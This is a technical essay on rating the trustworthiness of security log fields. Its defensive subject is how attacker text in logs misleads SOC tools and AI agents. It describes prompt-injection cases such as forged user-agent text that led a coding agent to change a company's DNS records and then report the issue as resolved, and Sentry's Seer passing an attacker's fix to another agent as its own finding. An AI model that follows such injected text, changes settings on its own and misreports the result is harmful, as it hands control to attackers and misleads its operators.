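A shared key doesn't show which machine sent a record. By default, Datadog allows an organisation up to 50 API keys and suggests a separate one for each way of deploying its software, so hundreds of machines may share a key. An intruder who takes the key from one of them can submit records in the name of any other. Against such an intruder, no field received through that channel can be rated more trustworthy than attacker-influenced.

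A log message can't be trusted more than the weakest step on its route allows. Suppose a router sends plain syslog over UDP to a relay, which forwards it to the collector over an encrypted connection with a certificate. The collector can verify that the messages came from the relay, but the relay can't verify who sent them. The router's messages therefore deserve no more trust than syslog sent directly to the collector over UDP.

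### Signing, authenticated agents and a second sensor

A team can raise the maximum trust it gives a channel by authenticating each agent separately. Elastic's `event.agent_id_status` field records whether the agent's claimed identity matches its certificate, so rules can check the result. Rules should require `verified`, because ECS omits the field when nobody performs the check, and a rule that rejects only `mismatch` would accept every unchecked record. The receiving system also has to overwrite any status already in the record, since an attacker could have forged it. Mail servers delete forged Authentication-Results headers for the same reason. The check covers only the agent's ID, so if the hostname matters, the team should use the verified ID to look it up in its own inventory and ignore the hostname in the record.

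If the source signs its records, a relay or an intruder in the log store cannot alter them without breaking the signature. The standard for signed syslog messages also numbers them so the collector can detect missing ones, which matters because an intruder may prefer deleting a record to forging one. Signed contents can still be false, since a machine will also sign a spoofed command line, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to use the signing key. Records that the machine signed and delivered before the break-in remain good evidence, provided the collector recorded when they arrived.

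Neither measure helps with what a compromised machine reports about itself. The defender needs a second sensor with its own clock and credentials that the intruder doesn't control, such as a firewall the intruder hasn't reached. Another agent on the same machine doesn't qualify if the intruder has administrator rights. If Defender lists a laptop as isolated but the firewall is still logging connections from it to the internet, either the isolation failed or the laptop's reply was false, and the analyst should cut the laptop off at the network either way. The firewall can also supply an independent time for a connection whose event time looks wrong.

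A second sensor confirms only what it can observe. The firewall records that the laptop connected to an outside address, but not which process opened the connection or that process's command line.

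## Attacker text that ends up in trusted fields

Even if a field has the right tier and arrives over an authenticated channel, its text can mislead someone once software copies it into a higher-tier field. The attacker doesn't need access to the pipeline, because the defender's tools do the copying.

### One file name in six places

Suppose a stranger emails an employee an attachment named `payroll-update-checked-by-it.js`. The mail server logs the delivery, a rule raises an alert about script attachments, an automated workflow opens a case, and a language model summarises the case for the next shift. The table shows the name at each of these steps, and the third column gives the tier a reader would probably assume from the field alone.

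| Step | Text | Tier a reader would assume | Tier the text deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | `attachment="payroll-update-checked-by-it.js"` | Attacker-written | Attacker-written |
| Normalised field | `file.name: payroll-update-checked-by-it.js` | Attacker-influenced | Attacker-written |
| Combined message | mx1 delivered payroll-update-checked-by-it.js to mlopez | System-generated | Attacker-written |
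| Alert title | Script attachment received: payroll-update-checked-by-it.js | System-generated | Attacker-written |
| Case note | Case opened for "Script attachment received: payroll-update-checked-by-it.js" | System-generated | Attacker-written |
| Model-written summary | mlopez received a payroll update script that IT had checked. | System-generated | Attacker-written |

Every program worked as its developers intended, except perhaps the model. Normalisation put the name in a field that also holds the names of files on the company's own servers, so you can no longer tell from the field that a stranger chose the name. The name then appears in the message and the alert title, surrounded by the defender's wording.

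The last step does the most damage because the model has turned a file name into a statement about what the IT department did. It has also dropped the hyphens and the extension, so a search for the original name would not find the sentence. The name contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in logs would not necessarily prevent this.

### Message fields and parsers

Many schemas have a field for a readable version of the whole event. In ECS, `message` can hold the source's log line or a sentence that software builds from other fields. OCSF also has a `message` attribute, along with `raw_data` for the record as it arrived and `unmapped` for values that fit nowhere else. These fields often repeat text that is also stored in its own field. If a team removes the user agent from a model's input but leaves in a message that contains it, the attacker's text still reaches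 the model.

Pandey and Bhujang count the raw message as attacker-controlled, which is the safe default. A team can make exceptions by source, such as classifying a backup program's messages as system-generated if the program only writes a fixed sentence with a time and a job number. A web server's messages would still count as attacker-written.

Parsers move text in the opposite direction, from one long string into several narrow fields. In this invented line, a mail gateway writes names and values separated by spaces, without quotation marks:

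```
sender=203.0.113.24 file=report.pdf verdict=clean verdict=malicious
```

The gateway wrote only the last verdict in this line. The first came from the sender, who named the attachment `report.pdf verdict=clean`. A parser that splits the line at spaces and keeps the first value for a repeated name will store `clean` as the gateway's verdict. Checking the field's type doesn't help, since `clean` is a permitted value. Keeping the last value works for this line but would fail for a gateway that writes the file name after the verdict. The reliable solution is for the gateway to quote or escape the file name and for the parser to decode it correctly.

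Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, measured the effect of a similar flaw in coding agents. When a conversation gets too long, these agents replace it with a summary. Before summarizing, five of the nine programs tested joined the conversation into one string, with a text label before each message to show who wrote it. These five programs did not escape labels that appeared inside files or web pages, so an attacker could forge one. The summary then attributed the attacker's text to the user in 87% to 100% of trials.

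The other four programs kept the author of each message in a separate typed field, and the attack never succeeded against them. The attacker's text often still reached the summary, but it was presented as the content of a document. For the programs that joined everything into one string, adding a warning about injected text to the prompt stopped only 13% to 25% of the attacks, because those programs had already discarded the information about who wrote what.

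### Alert titles

Detection products commonly let rule authors write the alert title as a template, such as `Script attachment received: {file.name}`, and fill in the value when the rule fires. This helps analysts tell alerts apart, but it puts attacker-written text in one of the most widely copied fields in a SOC. The title may appear in the alert queue, a chat notification, the subject line of a ticket and the opening of a case note, none of which shows where the template ends and the inserted value begins.

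A safer template has fixed wording and inserts only values that can't hold an outsider's text. For example, the title "Script attachment received by mlopez" still distinguishes one alert from another. The title is attacker-influenced because the sender picked the recipient, but the company chose the account name. The file name can go in a separate field beside the title, where analysts can see it and software can handle it according to its tier.

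Teams should also check alert titles from other vendors' products, because those vendors may use their own templates. A product's alert titles belong in the lowest tier until someone has tested which values the product inserts into them.

### Enrichment from sources the attacker runs

Enrichment fields look system-generated because a defender's tool fills them in, but the tool may have fetched their contents from the attacker. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima used a web response header to deliver injected text to a forensic agent during enrichment.

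The table covers common lookups about a suspicious domain or machine. WHOIS is the public record of who registered a domain, and a certificate is a file that links a name to an encryption key.

| Value added | Who chose it | Limits | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrant's organisation, from WHOIS | Whoever registered the domain | The registrar's form | Attacker-written |
| Domain's creation date, from WHOIS | The registry | A date | Attacker-influenced |
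| Web response header | Whoever runs the server | Header length the tool accepts | Attacker-written |
| Domain name in a publicly issued certificate | Whoever controls the domain | Length of a DNS name | Attacker-written |
| Organisation in a self-signed certificate | Whoever made the certificate | Length the tool accepts | Attacker-written |
| Machine's owner, from the company's inventory | The company | Existing entries | Attacker-influenced |

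A public certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, but not whether the words in the name are true, so a domain's owner can put a reassuring phrase in front of it and get a valid certificate for the resulting name. No outside party checks anything in a self-signed certificate.

A domain's creation date contains no text, but an attacker can buy an old domain from its previous owner, and a rule that flags new domains won't match it.

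An attacker who can't edit the company's own inventory can still choose which entry the software attaches to an event. If the attacker sends a syslog message with the hostname `payroll-db`, enrichment may add the payroll server's real owner, location and importance. These facts are correct, but they describe a machine that had nothing to do with the event.

An attacker who runs a source can also change its answers. A server may return one header to an automated tool and a different one to an analyst the next day. The pipeline should store each answer with the time and source of the lookup, so an analyst can see what the tool received.

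### Summaries written by models

In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, injected text worked best when the model was summarising logs. Without defences, injections that imitated the structure of the log succeeded in 96% of GPT-4o-mini's summaries, compared with 17% when the model only had to classify each log. The affected summaries rarely labelled the activity benign. More often they left out the attack, softened the description or stated that no action was needed. A program that looked only for explicit benign labels would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

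Warnings about a value can also disappear without any attack. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave models notes in which a claim that somebody had authorised an action was marked "unverified". Summarisers lost that status in 10% to 13% of outputs. Models that compressed notes for storage lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. These compressors had at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better. Still, a team can't rely on a phrase such as "file name supplied by sender" to survive in a summary. Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim as structured data.

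Software can't easily restore a lost label. Ordinary taint tracking follows a value as a program copies it through memory, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over to language models, which rewrite and summarise text or use it to choose an action. In agent memory tests described in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), filtering by source failed after summarisation because the source information was already gone. The pipeline therefore has to label text before merging it.

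### Sentry's Seer agent

Tenet Security's DEF CON presentation also included an attack in which Seer, Sentry's AI agent for analysing errors, passed injected text to another AI system as its own conclusion.

SC Media describes the chain with Cursor, a coding agent. The attacker's forged error event includes a "resolution" that involves running the attacker's software package. When Cursor calls Sentry, Seer reads the forged error and returns an analysis that presents the attacker's resolution as Seer's own finding. Cursor treats the finding as trusted and runs the package. The researchers said the attack could move from agent to agent in the same way with OpenAI's Codex.

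Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) likewise reports that Seer adopted the fake fix as its own conclusion. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Tenet called Seer "an insider that vouched for the attacker to the next" AI.

The attacker wrote the resolution that Sentry received, and it was still the attacker's text when it appeared in Seer's analysis. Seer had not verified that the fix was genuine. But because Seer is a known vendor's product, an engineer who assigned tiers by tool name would have put its analysis in the most trusted tier.

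It is unclear how often the chain works. Tenet's reported 90% success rate is for its Cloudflare attack on Claude Code, and SC Media gives no rate for Seer. Tenet had also shown that coding agents would act on forged Sentry errors they read directly, so we can't tell from the demonstration how much Seer's endorsement added. The demonstration does show that putting another model between the attacker's text and the agent doesn't by itself protect the agent.

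*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the memory of AI agents, treats all tool output as untrusted, whatever the tool's name or status. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) treats it as untrusted only if the tool's inputs were untrusted. This keeps more useful data in the higher tiers, but Cursor could do it only if Sentry reported which events Seer had read and who could have written them. Without that information, the safe choice is to treat all the output as untrusted.

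### The inheritance rule

A derived value is one that software computes or composes from other fields. It should inherit the lowest tier of any input, unless the operation removes the attacker's freedom to choose the result. With the tiers ordered from attacker-written at the bottom to system-generated at the top, the rule without its exception is:

tier of result = min(tier of input 1, tier of input 2, …, tier of input *n*)

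*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace the evidence behind an agent's actions, connects this kind of control to computer security research from the 1970s. *Causality Laundering* applies the same minimum to AI agents, giving each tool call the lowest trust level of any data that fed into it. In *APPA*, adding a value can tighten the restrictions on what an agent does but never relax them.

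To test for the exception, an engineer considers every input an attacker could supply and asks what outputs are possible. If the output is always the same, the attacker's freedom is gone. CloudTrail does this when it replaces a mistyped console user name with a fixed string. If the attacker can still affect the output but can't put readable text in it, the result is attacker-influenced. If the output can contain the attacker's text, it stays attacker-written. Here is the test applied to six operations:

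| Derived value | What the attacker can still choose | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash of an attachment | A few digits, by trial and error | Attacker-influenced |
| Length of a file name | A whole number | Attacker-influenced |
| Country looked up from an address | A country where they can rent or borrow a machine | Attacker-influenced |
| File name in lower case | Everything except capital letters | Attacker-written |
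| Risk score from 0 to 100 | Some of the facts that determine the score | Attacker-influenced |
| Model-written summary | Possibly whole sentences | Attacker-written |

Showing a model the hash, length and country doesn't expose it to an attacker's instructions, but these values can still mislead. The sender of the invented 31-character file name could easily have made it shorter or longer to avoid a rule about length. The country lookup must also handle bad input properly, because a tool that returns its input unchanged when it finds no match can copy a sentence from an X-Forwarded-For header into the country field.

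Suppose the risk score adds 50 points for a script attachment, 30 for a new sender and 20 for a recently registered domain. A script attachment sent by a stranger from a new domain scores 100, but the score falls to 50 if the same attacker sends it from a business partner's hacked mailbox. The formula belongs to the defender, but the attacker changed two of its three inputs by using a different account.

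A model can also produce the score. Ordinary code should reject any answer that isn't a number from 0 to 100, which keeps text out of the field. An injected instruction may still have determined the number, so if the model read attacker-written text, the score is attacker-influenced at best.

Any other step that raises a tier must also be independent of the model. *Causality Laundering* argues that a component that upgrades a value's trust must be outside the model and resist manipulation, and it treats doing this safely as an open problem. It suggests, as one option, approving a specific value or transformation instead of giving a component general permission to raise trust.

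Repeating a value doesn't raise its tier either. In the payroll example, the file name in the alert title, the case note and the summary all came from one email, though it could look like three sources agreeing. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* counts only independent trusted parties when deciding whether to raise an item's trust.

### What strict inheritance costs

Applied strictly, the rule soon labels most useful fields untrusted. A case with 30 web records might contain several hundred values, and if even one is a user agent, the summary is labelled attacker-written. Any report that draws on the summary then gets the same label. *Kairos* notes that tracking individual values through a language model is an unsolved problem, and that the usual alternative, giving everything in the model's context the same label, taints much of what an agent produces.

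If nearly everything is in the lowest tier, engineers will be tempted to make exceptions or ignore the labels. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* reports a related problem with a version of its defence that checked authorisation but lacked reliable records of where memories came from. That version blocked the attacks, but also harmless actions that had been confirmed.

Keeping values separate for as long as possible reduces the problem. A case can hold the count of failed logins, the affected account and the arrival times in separate fields, each with its own tier, alongside a summary in the lowest tier. Software that needs the count can then read it directly instead of extracting it from the summary. A model that receives only numbers and fixed codes can write a summary that rates as attacker-influenced, although that summary will lack details such as the requested path.

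For each derived field, the classification table should list its inputs and the operation that combines them, so that a change to an input's tier carries through to every field derived from it. Some vendors won't disclose how their products compute a value. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a research system unrelated to the Sentry service, treats a value as hostile if it can't identify the source. A log pipeline can do the same by putting unexplained fields in the lowest tier.

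## Using tiers to decide what drives rules, correlation and automatic response

Once a log value reaches the SIEM, it can match a detection rule, link separate events into one incident, close an alert or trigger a block. A false value does little harm in some of these uses and a great deal in others, so each use needs its own minimum tier.

| Use of the value | Attacker-written | Attacker-influenced | System-generated | Reason |
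|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | The attacker's own text is often the best evidence |
| Group events | Only as an extra link | Yes, if a later step can rejoin split groups | Yes | Changing the value splits one attack into several incidents |
| Close an alert or lower its severity | No | Only if it answers the question the alert raised | Yes, except a time by itself | Analysts rarely reopen a closed alert |
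| Start an automatic action | No | Only if the action is easy to reverse | Yes | An attacker could start it on purpose |
| Name the action's target | No | Only after a check against the company's inventory | Yes | An attacker could name somebody else |

A derived value, such as a risk score or a model's verdict, belongs in the column for the tier it inherited.

Time fields need an exception because the tier definitions don't account for an attacker's choice of when to act. The collector's arrival time is system-generated, but an intruder can influence it by waiting for the Sunday maintenance window. A rule that closes every alert arriving during that window will also close the alerts the intruder triggers.

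Most values that describe an attacker's activity are attacker-influenced at best, so a team that let only system-generated values trigger a block would block almost nothing. In practice, the conditions in the middle column therefore matter most.

### Raising suspicion and clearing it

Suppose a rule raises an alert when the user agent names a well-known attack tool. The field is attacker-written, but the rule is still worth having because some attackers never change the tool's default name. An attacker who does change it evades the rule but is no better off than if the rule didn't exist. Someone could also send the tool's name on purpose to cause false alarms, which would waste analysts' time and might make them miss a real alert.

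Suppose a rule ignores any request whose user agent names a trusted web crawler. An attacker can put that name in every request, and the rule will never alert an analyst to them.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* (August 2026) describes scanners that posed as 13 AI crawlers from eight companies while requesting private keys, password stores and `.env` files, which hold application secrets. Requests under six of the crawler names came from the same 824 addresses in almost equal volume. The scanners' user agent for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, matched the real one character for character, so no rule based on that field could tell the scanners from the crawler.

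AI companies also publish the addresses their crawlers use. A rule that checks the address as well as the name is much harder to get past, since the visitor has to receive replies at that address. Even then, the rule should use a match only to identify the sender. Genuine crawlers follow links that strangers publish, so the requested path may contain a stranger's text.

Conditions that clear suspicion are easy to miss because they are often part of rules that raise it. In the rule "Alert on any request for an `.env` file unless the user agent is ClaudeBot", everything after "unless" clears suspicion. An attacker might even get a team to write such a condition by using one harmless-looking value to trigger hundreds of false alarms a day. Somebody will probably add an exception for that value, and the attacker can then use it in the real attack.

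### Closing alerts automatically

Elastic Security Labs' *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* (2026) describes a working system that closes alerts in two ways. The first applies to alerts from cloud and login services. The system runs up to 16 database queries to check whether the source address belongs to the company, and if any query finds a match, it closes the alert without using a model. One query looks for a login from the same address in the past 24 hours that Okta, an identity service, rated as low risk.

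The published query compares the address but not the user, so an intruder who relays traffic through an employee's laptop, or who works from a shared office network, could match somebody else's safe login. Whether that matters depends on the alert. A familiar address is enough to check whether a login came from an unfamiliar network, but it hardly helps explain why an account deleted a thousand files. Elastic's engineers tag each rule with the checks that apply to it, so they can make this distinction when they write the rule.

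The remaining alerts go to a model, which must begin its answer with a verdict and a confidence level chosen from fixed lists. The system closes the alert if the answer is "False Positive" with high confidence. The fixed lists keep free text out of the verdict, but the verdict still inherits the tier of what the model read. If that included a user agent or a command line, then under the routing table the verdict could not close the alert by itself, though it could still be used to rank alerts for analysts.

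Elastic reads the verdict with a substring check, which looks for particular words in the answer. The check should cover only the first line, because the summary below it can run to 3,000 characters and may quote the attacker.

Elastic's system uses the sensor type, operating system and dataset name to choose which specialist models investigate a case. These fields suit the purpose because an outsider who sends a web request can't change them, although an intruder who controls a machine might be able to falsify what it reports about itself.

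### Grouping events

Software groups records into incidents by a correlation key, the field or fields that related records share. Attackers can benefit if the key splits their activity, because each piece may look too minor to investigate. They can also benefit if it merges their activity with an employee's, because the attack looks like part of the employee's normal work.

Manivannan and Alharthi built a system around a decoy storage bucket, which has tempting file names and which no legitimate program uses. When somebody touches the bucket, the system groups the CloudTrail events and a model writes an incident report. Events belong to the same group if they share a source address, access key, principal and bucket, and no gap between consecutive events exceeds 15 minutes. The grouping ignores the object key and user agent, the two fields that Manivannan and Alharthi class as client-supplied.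 They argue that an attacker therefore "cannot influence how their own activity is partitioned by choosing what to write".

Even as worded, this claim is false for the principal, which in a role session ends with the session name that the caller writes. An intruder can also change the grouping without writing anything. In the invented example below, one intruder sends four requests to the same bucket using the same role.

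| Time | Source address | Access key | Session name | What changed | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | 203.0.113.24 | Key 1 | nightly-backup | Nothing yet | 1 |
| 09:14 | 198.51.100.7 | Key 1 | nightly-backup | The network | 2 |
| 09:16 | 203.0.113.24 | Key 2 | report-export | The session | 3 |
| 09:50 | 203.0.113.24 | Key 1 | nightly-backup | 38 minutes since the first request | 4 |

The system would report four incidents. The third request has a new access key because, as AWS explains, CloudTrail logs the key of the temporary credentials, and every new session has new credentials. Manivannan and Alharthi describe this problem: grouping by the credential that CloudTrail records splits a campaign into one group per intruder session. Their grouping key still includes that credential, and their system looks up the longer-lasting identity behind it only after grouping the events.

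The grouping key does better at preventing merged groups. An intruder's events can merge with an employee's only if both use the same credentials from the same address. But AWS warns that the access key ID may be missing or empty. In those records, only the session name separates two people who use the same role from the same office, and an intruder there could copy a colleague's session name.

Nine of the ten test scenarios produced a complete report. In the tenth, the intruder listed the bucket's contents, waited 20 minutes and then retrieved data. The pause exceeded the 15-minute limit, so the system treated the activity as two unrelated incidents, though it described each correctly. The intruder did not change address or session partway through any scenario, so the tests did not cover the other ways of splitting a group.

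The paper's timing figures allow only 180 seconds for the wait before the system closes a group, which is hard to reconcile with a 15-minute limit. If 180 seconds is correct, a pause longer than three minutes would split a group.

### Rejoining split groups

A longer limit would not solve the problem, as Manivannan and Alharthi point out, because the intruder could wait longer and every report would arrive later. They propose a second step that compares each finished group with earlier ones and merges the two if a score is high enough:

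score = *w*₁ × overlap + *w*₂ × e^(−*g*/*H*) + *w*₃ × sequence + *w*₄ × shared objects

The overlap term counts matching parts of the key. In the second term, *g* is the gap between the groups and *H* is how far back the system looks. The sequence term is higher if the combined events look like the progress of a single attack, such as listing files and then downloading them. The last term measures how many objects both groups touched. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ set the importance of each term. Manivannan and Alharthi have not yet chosen the weights or *H*.

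If *H* is 24 hours, the exponential part is about 0.99 for a 20-minute pause and 0.78 for a six-hour one. The delay that defeated the prototype would therefore barely affect the score, but an intruder who waits longer than *H* still escapes.

The step considers an earlier group only if it has the same principal or the same access key. If "principal" means the recorded value, a new role session changes both, so the system never compares the new group with the earlier one. Elsewhere Manivannan and Alharthi refer to the durable principal, the identity behind the session. Matching on that would avoid the problem.

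The role identifier in CloudTrail's `sessionIssuer` section is more stable. With the same 15-minute limit, grouping by role and bucket would put the first three requests in the example into one incident. This does little harm on a decoy because nobody has a legitimate reason to access it. On an ordinary bucket, it would merge the activity of everyone who uses the role, so a team might keep the narrow key for individual sessions and use the role to link them.

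When an intruder switches to another role, the role identifier changes, but source identity persists and can connect the events. Red Canary notes that analysts previously had to follow access keys from one role to the next, and that source identity appears in the log of a later switch even if the caller's request omits it. Source identity is a good correlation key only where an administrator restricts its values.

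Manivannan and Alharthi have not built this second step, or most of the protection they say the system needs against injected text. The prototype leaves the two client-supplied fields out of its key but does nothing else to contain them. The missing protections are shortening and escaping the text, giving grouping software only a hash of it, marking it as data in the model's input, and escaping it in the report. Manivannan and Alharthi also propose a set of probes to test these protections.

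Hashing would keep readable text out of the grouping software, but an attacker could still make two hashes match or differ by repeating or changing an object name. An attacker-written value should therefore add a link only between groups that other fields already connect, and its absence should never separate them.

### Tools that blocked the wrong address

A block is more dangerous than a badly grouped incident because it affects whoever the software identifies as the target. Daniel Cid, who wrote the log-analysis tool OSSEC, demonstrated this in 2007 with DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts, three programs that protected servers against password guessing. They searched the logs of remote-login and file-transfer services for failed attempts and blocked the source addresses.

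Cid (2007), in *Log injection*, explains how a stranger could choose which address DenyHosts blocks. When a program connects to an SSH server, the usual service for remote logins, it first sends a line that identifies its protocol version. If the line is invalid, the server logs it word for word, followed by the sender's real address. Cid sent a line that imitated the log message for a refused login and included an address Cid had chosen. DenyHosts searched for that message anywhere in the log entry, so it matched the quoted text and took the address from it. After five repeats, the default threshold, DenyHosts blocked that address, even though it had never contacted the server.

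DenyHosts also accepted a keyword that stands for every address, so a stranger without a password could lock everyone out of remote login, as the Gentoo Linux security advisory *DenyHosts* (2007) confirms. Fail2ban had the same weakness with a different log message, and BlockHosts could take a false address from the user name in a failed file-transfer login.

In all these cases, the log contained the correct address, which was attacker-influenced and suitable for a temporary block, but the tools extracted the target from attacker-written text. Cid's correction for DenyHosts added one character to the search pattern so that it matched the imitated message only at the end of the entry. The server always adds its own words after the quoted text, so the false message no longer matched. Checking that the target was a single address would have stopped the lockout of all users, but not the block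 on a chosen victim.

In a reply to the Full Disclosure mailing list thread *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, Ormandy (2007) called these tools' whole approach fundamentally flawed. Ormandy had reported similar attacks the year before and recommended ignoring the password guessing and making users choose stronger passwords. Anyone determined to block addresses should read them from the system's own file of failed logins, which stores them in separate fields.

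Cid (2007) replied in the same thread that the developers had fixed the earlier flaw, in the user name, but that another log message had reintroduced the vulnerability. Cid agreed that all automatic responses carry serious risks. For example, someone who forges the source of a UDP packet can make an automatic system block an innocent address. A practical drawback of reading the separate file is that a central log server can't do it for other machines.

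Patching one message at a time left the tools vulnerable to attacks through other messages. Requiring the target of a block to come from a field the server fills in itself would have covered the user name, the protocol line and any messages added in later versions of the server.

### Checking what a model wants to do

Nguyen found the same error in a security system where a language model reads the logs and controls a firewall. The attacker only had to cause logged activity on a monitored machine and didn't need access to the SOC. In three of eight test scenarios, log text made the undefended system take a harmful action. In one, it blocked the network gateway, which connects the network to the outside.

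Nguyen's defence checks that every argument of a privileged action, such as the address to block, comes from a trusted, parsed field and never from the model's free text. None of the eight attacks succeeded against the full defence, but Nguyen tested only one model on one deployment. "Trusted" needs a precise definition, because X-Forwarded-For is also a parsed field and a visitor can write most of it.

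In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (2026), Addington has the model propose an action in a fixed format and list its evidence. Separate code permits a high-impact action only if the source of that evidence meets a minimum level of trust. The code also forbids disruptive actions against the most critical machines, whatever the logs contain, and treats a machine missing from the inventory as critical.

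The test had 50 synthetic incidents, 15 of which contained injected text or spoofed logs. On those 15, a model without the checks carried out harmful or incorrect actions 22% of the time. Requiring a fixed format reduced this only to 18%, possibly because a request to isolate the wrong machine can still be correctly formatted. The full set of checks reduced it to zero. The rate of correct responses to real threats fell from 98% to 94%.

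One part of Addington's design conflicts with trust tiers. It raises the trust score of a source field when the evidence from it turns out to be good:

new score = (1 − *η*) × old score + *η* × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the evidence was good and 0 if it was bad, and *η* sets how fast the score changes. Suppose a user agent field starts at 0.5, *η* is 0.1 and high-impact actions require 0.8. After nine good outcomes, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.81, and the field can justify isolating a machine. Most user agent values are accurate, so the field will often get a high score, but an attacker can still write anything in it, so a field's tier should limit how far its score can rise. The critical machines stay safe in Addington's design because their protection doesn't depend on the score.

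### The Cloudflare demonstration

Tenet Security's GhostJacking demonstration in August 2026 shows what can happen when nothing checks the arguments. Cloudflare runs a firewall in front of its customers' websites and manages their DNS records, which control where web and email traffic goes. SC Media reports that the researchers sent a request the firewall was sure to block, with a user agent that looked like a security scanner's report of a problem with the site's DNS. The firewall blocked the request and logged the user agent unchanged.

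An analyst then asked an AI agent, Cursor, to review the blocked requests. The agent could read the firewall log and change the account's settings. It accepted the supposed finding and tried to fix it by changing the record that holds the site's address and adding an alias to another domain. Those changes let the attacker redirect the company's web traffic and email. According to SecurityWeek, the agent then reported the issue as resolved.

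Tenet says the attack on Claude Code running the Sonnet 4.6 model succeeded 90% of the time. The news reports don't give the number of attempts. Infosecurity Magazine calls half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable, but that figure appears to reflect how many of these companies use the affected products. Tenet found at least 48 organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500, with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible.

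Every field in the log had its correct value. A tier rule would have stopped the attack when the agent tried to change the DNS record. The new address came from an attacker-written field, and the rule doesn't allow the target of an action to come from such a field, so software between the agent and Cloudflare should have refused the change.

That software can't reliably trace a value through a model, but it can require the new address to appear in an approved source, such as the company's list of its own servers. Refusing the change if the address appears in the logs would be a weaker check, because an attacker could write the address in pieces for the model to put together.

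Checking the arguments would not stop every attack. Injected text might cause an agent to delete a record, or to point a domain at an old server that the company still lists. The rule about starting an action prevents this, because it doesn't let a user-agent field start one. A blocked request could still lead the agent to open a ticket, but a DNS change would need a separate request from someone authorised to make it. Pandey and Bhujang likewise conclude that the most important defences separate the source of a field from the instructions a model receives.

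Tenet argues that the danger arises wherever one agent both reads outside data and can act on it. A team can avoid this by denying the agent that reviews firewall events permission to change settings, though an analyst then has to make genuine repairs separately. Tenet also recommends that a person approve every command, but someone who has just asked the agent to fix problems could easily approve a harmful change labelled as a fix. The approval screen should therefore show which field each new value came from, so the analyst can see that the replacement address came from the user-agent field of a blocked request.

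## Encoding attacker-written values for a language model

Checks on a model's actions limit what injected text can do, but the model still has to read some of that text, such as the paths requested in an attack on a website. Software can encode such a value before the model reads it, so that the model is less likely to mistake it for an instruction or part of the log's structure. Encoding doesn't raise the value's tier, because the model can still read the attacker's words.

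### One value from start to finish

In the invented request below, a shopper has pasted a search phrase from a document. The pasted text includes a line break and a zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen. The pipeline prepares the value for JSON, a text format that puts text values in quotation marks. The 50-character limit is unrealistically short so that the example stays small.

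| Step | Value after the step |
|---|---|
| Raw value | `/search?q=%22blue%20mugs%22%0Aunder%20%2410%E2%80%8B&sort=price` |
| Decode once | `/search?q="blue mugs"` (line break) `under $10` (zero-width space) `&sort=price` |
| Replace control and invisible characters | `/search?q="blue mugs"[U+000A]under $10[U+200B]&sort=price` |
| Truncate | `/search?q="blue mugs"[U+000A]under $10[U+200B]&sor` |
| Escape for JSON | `/search?q=\"blue mugs\"[U+000A]under $10[U+200B]&sor` |

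The last step adds delimiters and labels, and the model receives this:

```
{"field": "requested_address", "tier": "attacker-written", "length": 57, "shown": 50, "value": "/search?q=\"blue mugs\"[U+000A]under $10[U+200B]&sor"}
```

The pipeline applies these steps to a copy of the value. The raw value stays in the log store, where detection rules and analysts use it. The copy should carry the identifier of the record it came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that agents' own records hold identifiers, hashes and labels that point to the full content.

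Manivannan and Alharthi want an attacker's string to appear word for word in the finished incident report, because hiding evidence would be a failure too. A program can insert the string from the log store, escaped for the report's format, so the model doesn't have to copy it correctly.

### Decoding

Browsers percent-encode characters that can't appear in a web address, so a quotation mark becomes `%22`. If the pipeline didn't decode the value first, a line break would pass through the next step as the harmless characters `%0A` and could become a line break again later. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses between the stages of language-model systems, traces this risk to checking values before decoding them.

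One pass of decoding is enough, and no later program should decode the value again. An attacker can encode `%22` as `%2522`, which becomes `%22` after one pass and a quotation mark after two. If the second pass comes after the escaping step, the quotation mark reaches the model unescaped. Decoding repeatedly until the value stops changing would avoid this, but it would hide the double encoding, which attackers use to get past filters and analysts may want to see.

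Even a single decoding pass loses some evidence. Once decoded, an `&` inside a search phrase looks the same as the `&` that separates two parameters, so one parameter can appear to be two.

Decoding fails if the attacker picks an encoding the pipeline isn't set up to handle. *The Framing Gap* (2026) shows this with a filter that searched the output of GPT-4o for a secret. Once the filter could decode base64, hexadecimal and reversed text, none of those got the secret past it, but ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, did so every time. If analysts need the contents of a base64 command, software can decode it into a separate field, which stays in the lowest tier and goes through the remaining steps.

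### Control and invisible characters

A line break can make one log entry look like two, and invisible characters can carry text that a model reads but an analyst doesn't see. *SoK* (2026), a survey of types of prompt injection, notes that the security organisation OWASP lists invisible Unicode among the ways attackers encode injected text.

Replacing these characters with visible codes is better than deleting them. Deletion would have joined two words in the shopper's phrase, and sometimes the character is evidence. For example, the right-to-left override makes part of a file name display backwards, which can disguise a program as a document. But the codes make some ordinary text harder to read, because Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters in normal spelling. A visitor can also type `[U+000A]` by hand, so the pipeline should record how many characters it replaced.

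This step has no effect on a visible sentence in plain English.

### Truncation

A limit of 200 characters leaves an attacker about 33 words, enough for the eight-word injection that Pandey and Bhujang print. Truncation works better against long values that imitate several log entries, although an attacker can spread text over several records.

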